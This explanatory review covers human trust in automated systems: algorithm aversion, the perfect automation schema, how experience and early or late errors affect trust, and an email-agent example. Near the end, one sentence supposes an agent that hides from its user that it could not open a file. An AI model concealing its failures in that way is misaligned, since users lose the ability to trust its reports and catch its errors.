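# How familiarity, accountability and the ability to undo errors affect human trust in automated systems

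## What does it mean to trust an automated system, and how is that trust measured?

Trust in automation is a field of research on why people depend on, or sometimes refuse to depend on, machines that decide or act for them. Early work concentrated on the military, aviation, banking and manufacturing, according to Li, Wu and colleagues in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024). The field now also covers medical decision aids, robots, self-driving cars and AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by acting on files, accounts, websites or devices. One puzzle is why people keep using some systems after an error but stop using others. The reason may depend on how well they know the system, who is accountable for the error, or whether anyone can undo it.

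All three are involved when a student asks an agent to email a professor with a question about a project. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students this task, using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can send messages itself. The agent could misread a student's notes and send a question about the wrong project.

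Familiarity is what a person has learned about a system by dealing with it, including how it tends to fail. A student who has worked with the agent for months may know that it mixes up similar files, and may have learned to check for that. Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to explain an error and bear its consequences. The professor will expect the student to explain a message the student didn't write, and the company behind the agent may never hear of it. Recoverability is the degree to which people can notice an error's effects and then reverse, correct or compensate for them. Nobody can take the message back once the professor has read it, but a second email can correct it.

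### Trust, reliance and tolerance

Trust is willingness to depend on another party under uncertainty, when that party's failure would cause harm or loss. Reliance is what people do with a system, such as following its advice or letting it act. The two often go together, but Lee and See's *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review that shaped much of the later research, explains why they don't always. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

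Trust is calibrated when it matches how dependable the system is at the task. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours while its navigation system was malfunctioning, until it ran aground. Their example of distrust is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. They describe trust as highly specific if it follows the strengths of particular functions at particular moments. A student who lets an agent search folders but reads every email before it goes out has more specific trust than one who trusts the agent equally with every task. A later review, *Trusting Automation*, argues that the focus on calibration neglects the relational side of working with more capable automation,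 including cooperation.

Error tolerance is how much error a person accepts before trusting or using a system less. It differs from trust because it concerns the response to failure. Two students might both rate their trust in an agent at four out of five, yet one might abandon it after a single bad email while the other keeps using it after five. Error tolerance also differs from acceptance, a term from research on technology adoption. In that field's classic 1989 model, people's readiness to use a technology depends on how useful and easy to use it seems. Someone can accept a tool in that sense and still have no patience with its mistakes. Researchers in social robotics use "tolerance" to mean a person's resistance to alarming stories about autonomous machines in general. People can have that kind of tolerance without ever encountering such a machine, whereas error tolerance only becomes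 visible when a particular machine fails. Error tolerance can also differ between equally accurate helpers, as in algorithm aversion, where people prefer a human to an algorithm that performs at least as well.

### Where the older models put the three factors

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research on people. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They trace it to three qualities perceived in the other party: ability (competence in the domain at issue), benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts, beyond any selfish motive) and integrity (adherence to principles that person finds acceptable). People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before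 they know anything about the other party.

The next step in the model is the important one for errors. A person compares the level of trust with the level of perceived risk, and takes the risk only if trust is the greater:

trust > perceived risk → the person acts on the trust

Perceived risk here covers the stakes and the chances of gain or loss in the situation itself, apart from anything to do with the particular party being trusted. Mayer and colleagues do not discuss undoing errors, but recoverability would belong under perceived risk. If the student's mail program held every message for an hour before sending it, the risk would fall, and the student might let the agent send email freely without trusting it any more than before.

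Mayer and colleagues treat accountability similarly. They describe an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish any harm the colleague did, and they count this as cooperation without trust. They suggest that strong controls can even hold trust back, since good behaviour under control may look like mere compliance. The example transfers badly to machines because it assumes that whoever does the work can be threatened with punishment, and nobody can punish an email agent in the way a manager punishes an employee. Whoever answers for the agent is a third party, which their model of one person's trust in another does not include.

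Familiarity fits into Mayer and colleagues' model of trust because the outcome of each risk a person takes on another party changes how they see that party's ability, benevolence and integrity. The person therefore has more evidence to judge by as the relationship continues. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship and benevolence to matter more over time.

Lee and See adapted this scheme to machines. They replaced ability with performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably it does it. They replaced integrity with process, meaning how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation, and benevolence with purpose, meaning why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. For the email agent, performance is its record of correct messages, process is how it picks out the relevant notes, and purpose is whether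 its makers meant it to write to professors. Lee and See discuss familiarity throughout, and cite a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. They address accountability only indirectly, as when people trust an unknown engineer because engineers are trained and regulated. None of the three bases covers recoverability, although Lee and See's definition of trust includes vulnerability.

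Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model, based on a review of experiments published between 2002 and mid-2013, divides trust into three types by source. Dispositional trust is a person's stable tendency to trust, which varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the task's risk or time pressure. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system before using it and learns while using it. Learned trust is almost entirely a matter of familiarity. The ability to undo errors could affect situational trust as part of risk, and accountability could affect it as another circumstance, but the model has no separate category for either.

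More recent work has begun to include factors that earlier work left out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a conceptual framework for handing tasks to AI, lists reversibility among the task characteristics relevant to delegation.

### Familiarity, confidence and trust

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann drew different distinctions in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann, 2000), an essay that predates all three models. He treats familiarity as an unavoidable fact of life, the known world within which people form any expectations at all. This is broader than experience with one system. Trust has to develop within a familiar world, but Luhmann warns against confusing familiarity with trust.

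Trust requires a choice made despite possible disappointment, such as buying a used car that may prove a dud or leaving a babysitter alone in the apartment. Confidence is the normal state in which people expect things to go well and consider no alternative, as when they go for a Sunday walk without weighing the chance that a car will leave the road and hit them. When things go wrong, a person who was merely confident blames something external, while a person who trusted has to consider their own part in it and may regret the choice.

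By this standard, many dealings with automation are matters of confidence. Few people decide whether to trust the software that routes their phone calls. Handing an email to an agent is a choice, and so a matter of trust, at least until it becomes a habit and the user stops considering the alternative. Luhmann adds that trust is only required where a bad outcome would make a person regret the decision. Being able to reverse the outcome without loss would remove much of that regret, so an undo function may work by making trust less necessary, as the threshold in Mayer and colleagues' model also implies. Researchers have to measure trust and reliance separately to know whether an undo function raises trust or replaces it.

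### Measuring trust by asking

Researchers usually measure trust as an attitude with questionnaires. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures, describes the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when experimenters varied how trustworthy a system was, and scores on the short form predicted people's intention to rely on the system.

In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) measured trust by averaging respondents' agreement, from 1 to 5, with nine statements. The statements cover competence, benevolence, perceived risk and "structural assurance", the belief that legal, contractual or physical safeguards back a technology. Perceived risk and structural assurance are close to recoverability and accountability, but the average combines them with the other items, so two people can reach the same score for different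 reasons. Beltrão and colleagues argue that the highest score is not the best one, since complete trust may be overtrust. They based their proposed score ranges on responses from 938 people who had watched short videos about facial recognition or biometric payment but had not tested the systems. The ranges therefore cannot show whether anyone's trust matched the systems' actual performance.

### Measuring trust by what people do

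Experimenters can also measure trust by putting something at stake. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants received 100 points, convertible into money, and chose how many to send to an AI. The experimenters tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. For example, a participant who sent 60 points kept 40, and the AI received 180. If the AI returned 90, the participant ended with 130. The number of points sent measured trust. Participants could not take the points back or penalise the AI, so the game is a fairly pure test of willingness to be vulnerable, though people who like gambling would also send more.

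Uptake of advice is a common measure for decision aids. A person makes an estimate, sees the system's advice and then gives a final answer. The weight placed on the advice is

(final answer − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 130 has moved 30 of the 40 points toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.75. A high weight does not prove good judgement. If a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, a user who accepts all its advice relies on it fully and is wrong 20 times. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that also checked whether people accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice.

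With agents, researchers can record the delegation rate, which is the share of tasks that people hand over. Permission settings give more detail, because a user may let an agent read email and draft replies but require approval before it sends anything. Respondents in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) similarly distinguished between how much of a task an AI should carry out, how much it should lead, and who should have the final say. But if a user has never opened the settings menu, the defaults are not evidence of how much they trust the agent.

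### When stated trust and reliance part

In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) recorded both trust and delegation. Their 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students in Milan, each judged an AI's answers to questions about seven short videos. After each video, they rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said what they would do with the AI on a similar task in future. The table shows how many times they made each choice.

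| Trust rating | Reject the AI's help | Use it but check | Delegate fully | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 56 | 64 | 2 | 122 |
| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 | 153 |
| 4 | 0 | 37 | 27 | 64 |

Trust and delegation rose together, but even when participants gave the highest trust rating, they said they would check the AI's work in 37 of 64 trials (58 per cent). They reported high trust (3 or 4) in 217 of the 392 trials but chose full delegation in only 48, so a researcher's findings would depend on which measure they used. With trust held constant, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22 per cent with each successive task, and Chiatti and colleagues could not tell whether learning, habit or fatigue was responsible. Participants only stated what they would do, so the gap between trust and actual delegation might be larger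 or smaller.

Students in Pochampally and colleagues' email task showed a similar gap. On average, they rated their trust in the agent 3.10 out of 5, near the middle of the scale, but rated their desire for it to ask before acting 4.65.

People may also use a system heavily without trusting it. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted teaching assistants but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. The same students doubted AI systems but used them heavily because the systems were always available and nobody was there to judge them. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they show that heavy use is poor evidence of trust.

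### Testing one factor at a time

Researchers often use written scenarios to find out what causes trust or reliance. In a vignette experiment, people judge a scenario whose details vary at random, so a difference in average answers between versions is an effect of the detail that changed. For example, half might read that the student could recall the email, and half that the student could not. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options with several randomly varied features, such as two agents that differ in how long the person has used them, who is liable for mistakes and how long an action stays reversible. Researchers measure how much a feature matters by the change in how often people pick an option when that feature changes. Both methods record what people say they would do about an imagined error.

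Few studies test familiarity, accountability and recoverability together, though a conjoint experiment could compare their effects on trust. Research on familiarity came mainly from studies of operators and their machines, and research on accountability from law, management and moral psychology. Recoverability has mostly been a concern in software design. Pochampally and colleagues used tasks that varied in privacy, stakes and reversibility, and found no earlier empirical work establishing which of those matters most when they conflict.

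## Are people less forgiving of machines than of other people?

In experiments, people often lose more confidence in a machine than in a person after seeing errors, but the difference is sometimes small, and it can reverse when they expected more of the person to begin with. Writers on automation often make the broader assumption that people punish a machine's error more than a person's. In *Robophobia*, the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods calls this a bias against nonhuman decision-makers and argues that it leads people to prefer worse-performing humans to better-performing machines on the roads and in courts, hospitals and the military. If people simply dislike errors made by machines, then familiarity, accountability and the ability to undo errors explain less about their trust in automated systems.

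### Watching a forecaster make mistakes

The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 people in total. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They predicted the percentile at which real past students had ranked among their classmates, and could use a statistical model that also predicted these percentiles.

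Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students and the true results. Another made its own forecasts and then saw the true results. A third group saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth saw none. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

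The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in every study. When the task was to predict students' success, human forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's. In two studies about airline passenger numbers in US states, they had nearly twice as much error. Yet people who had seen the model's results bet on it less often than people who hadn't. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human make forecasts, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even people who had seen the model do better were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

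The effect was not always large. In the biggest study, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at people who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a forecast exactly right. Among these people, 63 per cent of those who had not seen the model's forecasts bet on it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had seen its forecasts, including its errors.

Four of the five studies compared the model with the participant's own judgement. Only the last study, with 354 people, compared it with another person, a stranger who had taken part in the first study. Participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. Those who had seen neither forecaster at work gave the model 3.30 and the stranger 3.11. Those who had watched only the model gave it 2.86, and those who had watched only the stranger gave the stranger 2.79. Confidence was therefore 0.44 points lower for the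 model and 0.32 points lower for the stranger, so people were only slightly less forgiving of the machine. The difference was larger in the bets, because seeing the stranger's errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the stranger.

Participants were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues warn against comparing separate experiments too closely, but the pattern suggests that some apparent aversion to machines is attachment to one's own judgement.

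A larger loss of confidence in a machine can also be a reasonable correction. In the biggest study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right, and expected to get 16.7 right themselves. The true figures were 6.0 and 2.2. The model fell short of expectations by 24.4 states and the humans by 14.5, so people had more reason to lower their opinion of the model. But that doesn't justify choosing the worse forecaster. In the study with strangers, participants would have earned an average of $1.79 by using the model's forecasts and $1.38 by using the stranger's.

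Seeing an algorithm make errors does not always put people off it permanently. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) later argued in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

### One piece of bad advice

A fairer test would have a machine and a person whom people trust equally make the same mistake. *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) came close to this. According to Quartz, which covered the experiment before publication, 160 undergraduates made forecasts for scheduling hospital rooms, a task new to them. They had advice from either an "advanced computer system" or a human specialist in managing operating rooms, and initially reported equal trust in both. Halfway through the 14 rounds, the adviser gave them bad advice. Use of the computer's advice then fell from 70 per cent to less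 than 45 per cent, while use of the human's advice fell by about 5 per cent.

Those figures come from a version that the researchers were about to present at a 2016 conference. In the abstract of the published paper, Prahl and Van Swol don't give the percentages, but they confirm that use of automated advice fell significantly more than use of human advice after the error. They also report that people did not generally prefer human advice, so the gap did not come from an existing dislike of computers.

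Quartz describes the 70 and 45 per cent as how often people consulted the computer, but *Mortal Versus Machine* (Prahl, 2018), a dissertation that includes this experiment, measures use of advice by the weight people place on it. If the percentages are average weights, people relied less on the computer's advice after the error, but a quarter of them did not necessarily stop using it. This is still better evidence of a double standard than the forecasting studies, because people relied on the two advisers equally before the error.

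Prahl then tested what happens when a machine takes over from a person. Participants made ten forecasts with one adviser and ten more with a replacement. They used an automated adviser more at first if it had replaced a human rather than another automated adviser, but less after bad advice. Prahl attributes this to a contrast effect, in which people who have just dealt with a fallible person expect even more of the machine. If that is right, an organisation that replaces staff with software should expect more enthusiasm at the start and a worse reaction to the first mistake than one that replaces older software.

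### The expectation that machines are perfect

Researchers usually explain these results by what they call the perfect automation schema. People expect machines to be reliable, though rigid, and expect other people to make mistakes but adapt. The same mistake therefore surprises them more when a machine makes it.

Another reason given in Prahl's review of the research is that people may take a machine's mistake as a warning that it will make similar ones, since they assume it follows a fixed program and cannot adjust. Participants in the forecasting studies held similar beliefs. On a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the person is much better), the ratings of those who compared the model with a stranger averaged 3.81 for learning from mistakes and 3.77 for getting better with practice.

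These explanations suggest different remedies. If surprise is the problem, warning people that a system will sometimes fail should make them more tolerant. If people fear that the error will happen again, a warning may do little, and they would need to see that the system had changed.

Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, used two vignette experiments to test how expectations affect those reactions. In the first, 541 US adults read about either a patient who died after brain surgery or a plaintiff who lost a lawsuit over stolen life savings. The surgeon or jury was human in some versions and an "AI Robot" in others. Participants rated the outcome as less fair when AI was responsible. On a scale from 1 to 5, their fairness ratings averaged 2.28 for AI and 2.72 for humans.

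Jones-Jang and Park estimated how much each of two beliefs affected this 0.44-point gap. Participants thought the AI had performed less consistently than the human, which accounted for 0.10 points. They also thought it had less control over the outcome, which made them more lenient towards it and narrowed the gap by 0.03 points. Neither belief explains the remaining 0.37 points. The evidence on expectations is also indirect, because participants rated the AI's consistency after reading about a single failure and never said what they had expected beforehand. In addition, the human surgeon was a Harvard-trained veteran, while the robot had no stated credentials.

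In the second experiment, 599 people read that they had lost a lawsuit or failed to get their dream job, after experts had put their chance of success at either 97 per cent or 50 per cent. Participants judged AI more harshly than humans when the chance was 97 per cent, but about equally when it was 50 per cent. Jones-Jang and Park conclude that people punish AI for falling short of perfection. But the 97 per cent was the applicant's chance of getting the job, not the accuracy of the AI. Someone who misses out on a near-certain job has good reason to think the decision was wrong, whereas someone with an even chance may have lost to a better candidate. A safer conclusion is that people were harder on AI than on humans when the decision looked like a mistake.

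### Results that point the other way

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer a machine's advice. In six experiments, participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, even though they did not know how the algorithm worked. Other researchers, when asked to predict the result of one experiment, predicted the opposite.

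The finding can be reconciled with algorithm aversion because Logg and colleagues measured how much people use advice, whereas the aversion studies measured how people respond after the advice proves wrong. Participants in the forecasting studies who had not seen either forecaster at work also had more confidence in the model. The same person could therefore prefer an algorithm at first and abandon it after a bad forecast.

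Collins, in *Algorithm aversion*, quotes findings that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which again suggests that they are attached to their own judgement. The preference also weakened among professionals who make forecasts regularly. They relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

*Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, offers a more direct challenge. Each participant built a block structure guided by a teammate, either a person following a script or a robot with human-like features. Guo measured trust after a successful round, after a round in which the teammate made a mistake, and after the teammate had apologised, explained the mistake and promised to do better.

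The human's mistake reduced trust more than the robot's did, the opposite of what Guo had expected. Participants had trusted the robot less from the start. After the apology, trust in the robot returned to its original level, but trust in the human did not fully recover. With about 40 participants split between two kinds of teammate, the study is too small to settle the question alone. It has an advantage over the vignette experiments, because participants worked in the same room as the teammate and the mistake spoiled something they were building.

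### What the direction depends on

In the three experiments that compared a machine with another person before and after an error, the starting point differed.

| Experiment | Who had more trust at the start | Who lost more after the error |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, model and stranger | The model, slightly | The model, slightly |
| Prahl and Van Swol | Neither | The computer, by a wide margin |
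| Guo | The human | The human |

Two of the three results fit the rule that whichever is trusted more at first, the machine or the person, loses more trust after a mistake. This extends the perfect automation schema to people as well as machines, since a mistake disappoints people most when they expected most. It may also happen because a high rating has further to fall. Neither reason explains Prahl and Van Swol's result, because people in that experiment trusted the computer and the specialist equally at first. They may have had different reasons for trusting each, and trusted the computer only for its accuracy. They also said they had much more in common with the human adviser, although they had no relationship with either.

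People's starting expectations may depend on how the advisers are described and on the task. Prahl found in a review that people tend to follow automated advice more than human advice in the early rounds of an experiment, especially when the experimenter describes both sources as experts. In the few studies where people began by mistrusting the machine, they had no information about either adviser's expertise. Prahl also suggests that people favour machines for detecting something already present, such as a weapon in an X-ray of luggage, and humans for forecasting. This doesn't always hold, since Logg and colleagues found a preference for algorithms in tasks that included forecasts.

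Stakes may matter too. Jones-Jang and Park suggest that they found harsh judgements of AI because their scenarios involved surgery, lawsuits and jobs, whereas Logg and colleagues used more ordinary tasks. But Jones-Jang and Park's scenarios were also strange. A plaintiff who loses before a robot jury may object to the unusual procedure as much as to the verdict. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, studied the role of conventionality in two studies with 1,199 people. If conventionality accounts for much of the harshness, people should become more tolerant of AI in a job simply because AI has become the usual way of doing it.

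The result can also depend on what researchers ask. In Guo's experiment, overall trust in the robot recovered better than trust in the human. But when Guo looked only at participants' willingness to rely on their teammate, the gap in the human's favour had widened again by the end. In the surgery and lawsuit scenarios, participants rated fairness, which is different from both trust and willingness to rely. A person may call an AI's decision unfair and still follow its next recommendation. They may also stop using an AI without holding a grudge against it.

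In *Rage Against the Artificial Intelligence?*, Oomen, Gonçalves and Mols analysed news articles and social media posts about seven actual uses of AI. They argue that people mostly objected to a lack of transparency, consent or influence over the decision, and less often to the technology itself. People might well have made similar complaints about a human official who made decisions in secret.

### Errors on the road

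Woods's case for a general bias against machines relies heavily on self-driving cars. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the governor shut the programme down. Crashes involving human drivers killed 1,010 people on the state's roads that year, and the governor announced no comparable change. Woods also cites Tesla's figures of one crash per 3.34 million miles with its driver-assistance system engaged, against a national average of one per 492,000 miles.

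These comparisons are weaker than they look. Human drivers cover vastly more miles than a test fleet, so total deaths are poor evidence of which is safer. Tesla's figure comes from cars that still had a human at the wheel, and drivers can choose to use the system where driving is easiest. A fatal crash also justifies a different response when software was driving. The state can take one bad driver off the road, but every car that runs the same software may have the same fault. Suspending the whole fleet while engineers look for the cause can therefore be sensible, even if the cars turn out to be safer than human drivers.

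Woods acknowledges that the examples probably reflect different motives, and that people who fear military robots are not making the same judgement as patients who want a human doctor. Woods has stronger evidence for medicine, citing studies in which patients preferred a human provider even after hearing that the human was less effective. But patients can have that preference without having seen a machine make a mistake, so it is not evidence that they forgive machines' mistakes less than people's.

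### Does anyone forgive "human error"?

The premise also assumes that people readily forgive each other's mistakes. In April 2026, the technology writer Om Malik published an essay arguing that people forgive human error "as if it were weather" and treat machine error as heresy. Three recent security failures prompted the essay. Anthropic had exposed unreleased files and then published 512,000 lines of its internal code by mistake, and attackers had got into the software package Axios through a maintainer's account. Each failure was put down to human error, an explanation Malik thought the public had accepted calmly. Malik suggested that a similar failure by an AI would have caused far more alarm, and cited Jones-Jang and Park's study as part of the reason.

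Courtney Nash of the Resilience in Software Foundation and John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of Etsy, objected. Both specialise in resilience engineering, the study of how complex systems fail and recover. A follow-up, *What's wrong in my thinking about Errors?* (Malik, 2026), summarised Nash's argument that people don't forgive human error but use the phrase "human error" to close an investigation, often by scapegoating an operator. A reader who had investigated mining accidents gave an example. Investigators there could never simply conclude that a worker was hurt by putting an arm into a machine. They had to ask whether the guard was missing, and then why, perhaps because the job was too difficult with the guard in place. Nash agreed with the comparison.

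Malik also printed a blunter criticism, apparently from Allspaw's email, that the research in the essay "actually undermines" its argument. This is partly fair. Malik quoted Jones-Jang and Park on unmet expectations but left out their finding that people were more lenient towards AI when they thought it had less control. Malik also quoted a study that found that people forgive humans more readily than machines and also blame humans more for errors. But in both of Jones-Jang and Park's experiments, people still judged AI more harshly overall, so their study does not contradict Malik outright.

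Nash and Allspaw are right that a calm public reaction is poor evidence of forgiveness. An employee may lose a job over an error that customers barely notice. Customers may also tolerate an error without forgiving anyone, and keep using the service because they have no good alternative, as with the six-hour Facebook outage of 2021 that Malik mentions.

Their objection concerns how organisations explain accidents. Prahl and Van Swol measured whether people kept taking advice from an adviser who had been wrong, so the objection can be right without undermining the experiments. Blaming an individual may even help an organisation keep its customers' trust, because it implies that the rest of the system is sound. When software fails by itself, the organisation has no operator to blame, so customers may be quicker to doubt the whole system.

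Malik's most useful point is that people have much less experience of how AI fails than of how other people fail. They know about tiredness, haste and stolen passwords, and have built up defences against them over decades. A model can also repeat the same error everywhere it is used. Someone who can't tell whether a mistake is a one-off or the first of thousands has reason to be cautious after seeing it, however forgiving they are. That caution could look like prejudice in an experiment, but it should ease as people learn which errors a system tends to make.

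## Does experience with a system make people more tolerant of its errors?

Experience probably makes people more tolerant of a system's occasional errors. However, the best evidence comes from relationships between people, and people sometimes seem to tolerate a machine's errors only because they haven't noticed them. Experience can give people a better estimate of how often the system fails and teach them which errors to expect, so they know where to check. It can also create habits, and a person who approves a system's work out of habit may stop checking it. Any of these three effects might explain why a student keeps using an email agent after it asks a professor about the wrong project.

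### How a good record softens a failure

Suppose a student believes that an agent gets 80 per cent of messages right, and holds that belief about as firmly as if they had seen it send ten messages, eight of them correct. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, then works like a running tally. Each new message adds one to the total, and each correct message also adds one to the number correct. In terms of the student's belief,

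new belief = old belief + (outcome − old belief) ÷ (messages in the tally + 1),

where the outcome is 1 for a correct message and 0 for a wrong one. If the next message is wrong, the tally becomes 8 out of 11, and the belief falls from 80 to 73 per cent. If the agent had first sent 90 correct messages, the tally would have stood at 98 out of 100. The same error would have brought it to 98 out of 101, or 97 per cent.

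A student who has only heard that the agent is nearly perfect might also start at 98 per cent confidence, but that belief carries only as much weight as experience with ten messages would give it, so this student's confidence falls furthest.

| Student | Belief before the error | Messages in the tally | Belief after the error | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little experience | 80% | 10 | 73% | 7 points |
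| Long good record | 98% | 100 | 97% | 1 point |
| High expectations, little experience | 98% | 10 | 89% | 9 points |

High expectations and long experience both raise trust, but high expectations can make people less tolerant of errors, while long experience can make them more tolerant. The perfect automation schema describes people with high expectations and little experience, whose confidence has the least evidence behind it and can fall the furthest.

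The tally is a reliable guide only if the agent stays the same and its errors are much alike. If the company behind the agent replaces the underlying model, the old record becomes less useful and new errors deserve more weight. An unusual error may also expose a fault that 90 routine messages could not have revealed. Even when the tally is reliable, the record may be poor. If 60 of 100 messages were correct, one more error would hardly change the student's opinion of the agent, but the student might already think too little of it to keep using it.

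### How far people revise their beliefs

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether people follow Bayes' rule when they learn how accurate an AI is. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant on ten questions in each of three tasks. The assistant was right 30 per cent of the time when checking grammar, 60 per cent when planning travel and 90 per cent when answering questions about images. For each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

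Before each task, participants also said what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong answer. Biswas and colleagues used these replies to work out how firmly each person held their starting belief, and so how far Bayes' rule would move it. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about 52 per cent as far as the rule prescribed. Other ways of handling inconsistent replies gave 47 to 49 per cent. At 52 per cent, the inexperienced student's belief would fall by about 4 points after an error instead of 7.

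Despite the apparent conflict, this finding may be compatible with the forecasting experiments in which people became less willing to use a model after seeing it err. Those participants made one choice between the model and another forecaster, and a small fall in confidence can change the choice when people rate the two almost equally. The 52 per cent figure also combines reactions to right and wrong answers, so errors may still have affected people more than successes did.

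People who revise their trust slowly under-react to errors, so they will go on trusting a system for some time after it gets worse. They will also need a longer run of successes before they trust a good system as much as they should.

Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. For every ten points higher they rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, their initial rating on the next was about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That is a strict standard, since success at one task is some evidence of a system's general ability. But carrying trust over can mislead users of a general-purpose agent. A student who has seen an agent summarise lecture notes well for months may trust it to write to professors, a task at which it has no record.

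### Early and late failures

Between people, a breach of trust does less lasting harm when it follows a period of good conduct. *Effect of relationship experience on trust recovery following a breach* (Schilke, Reimann and Cook, 2013) reports this result from two experiments in which people repeatedly decided whether to entrust money to a partner. According to Medical Xpress' *In longterm relationships, the brain makes trust a habit* (2013), people whose partner betrayed them early were more likely to keep their money in later rounds, and took longer to decide. After a late betrayal, participants had more activity in the lateral temporal cortex, a brain region associated with habitual decisions. People may therefore have forgiven a late betrayal partly out of habit, without working out that one lapse in a long record meant little. Activity in one brain region is weak evidence of how people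 think, but the quicker decisions after a late betrayal also fit this explanation.

Lount, Zhong and colleagues (2008), in *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot*, followed the recovery for longer. They had 138 undergraduates play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well by cooperating but each can gain by exploiting the other. The students thought they were playing another person, but their partner was a computer program. With some students, the program defected (refused to cooperate) in two consecutive rounds, then cooperated for 30 rounds whatever the student did, so these students all had the same time to recover.

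| When the partner defected | Students' cooperation in the last ten rounds | Rating of the partner's trustworthiness, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 69% | 4.57 |
| Rounds 6 and 7 | 77% | 5.19 |
| Rounds 11 and 12 | 92% | 5.07 |
| Never | 88% | 6.28 |

Students who had experienced a late breach cooperated about as much in the last ten rounds as students who had experienced none, but they rated their partner more than a point less trustworthy. A researcher who measured only cooperation would therefore have overestimated how fully they had forgiven their partner.

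A running tally of good and bad rounds cannot explain why the early breach did so much more damage than the later one. If the tally starts at eight out of ten, two bad rounds and 30 good ones bring it to 38 out of 42, or 90 per cent. With ten extra good rounds before the breach, it reaches 48 out of 52, or 92 per cent, and the order of the rounds does not affect either figure. The students behaved as if first impressions counted for more than later evidence, so a reliable agent that fails in its first week may have trouble regaining its user's trust.

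Starting expectations matter too. In *When Trust Backfires*, which also reports on repeated prisoner's dilemma games, people with low initial trust were more willing than people with high trust to keep cooperating after an early defection. The kind of breach may also matter. *Investigating multidimensional organisational trust through breach*, a study of employees and their leaders, found that trust was more likely to recover if the relationship had been strong, but less likely if the leader had lied or betrayed a confidence. People might similarly forgive an agent that misreads a file more readily than one that hides that it couldn't open it.

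An experiment with AI seems at first to contradict the studies of early and late breaches. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to review 14 images that an AI had classified. Participants imagined being either military operators or social media moderators. The AI made either no errors or one, which was minor or severe and came on the first image, the last image or one in between. The two settings, two severities and four timings (counting "never") made 16 conditions. Every error was a false alarm, in which the AI flagged something harmless.

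Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. After a severe error, the average was 2.98 if the error came first and 2.72 if it came last, compared with 3.40 in the matching groups that saw no error. Minor errors made almost no difference, whenever they came. Late, severe errors reduced trust most clearly in the military setting. But when Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no error, the difference in the effect of timing between severe and minor errors was no longer statistically significant.

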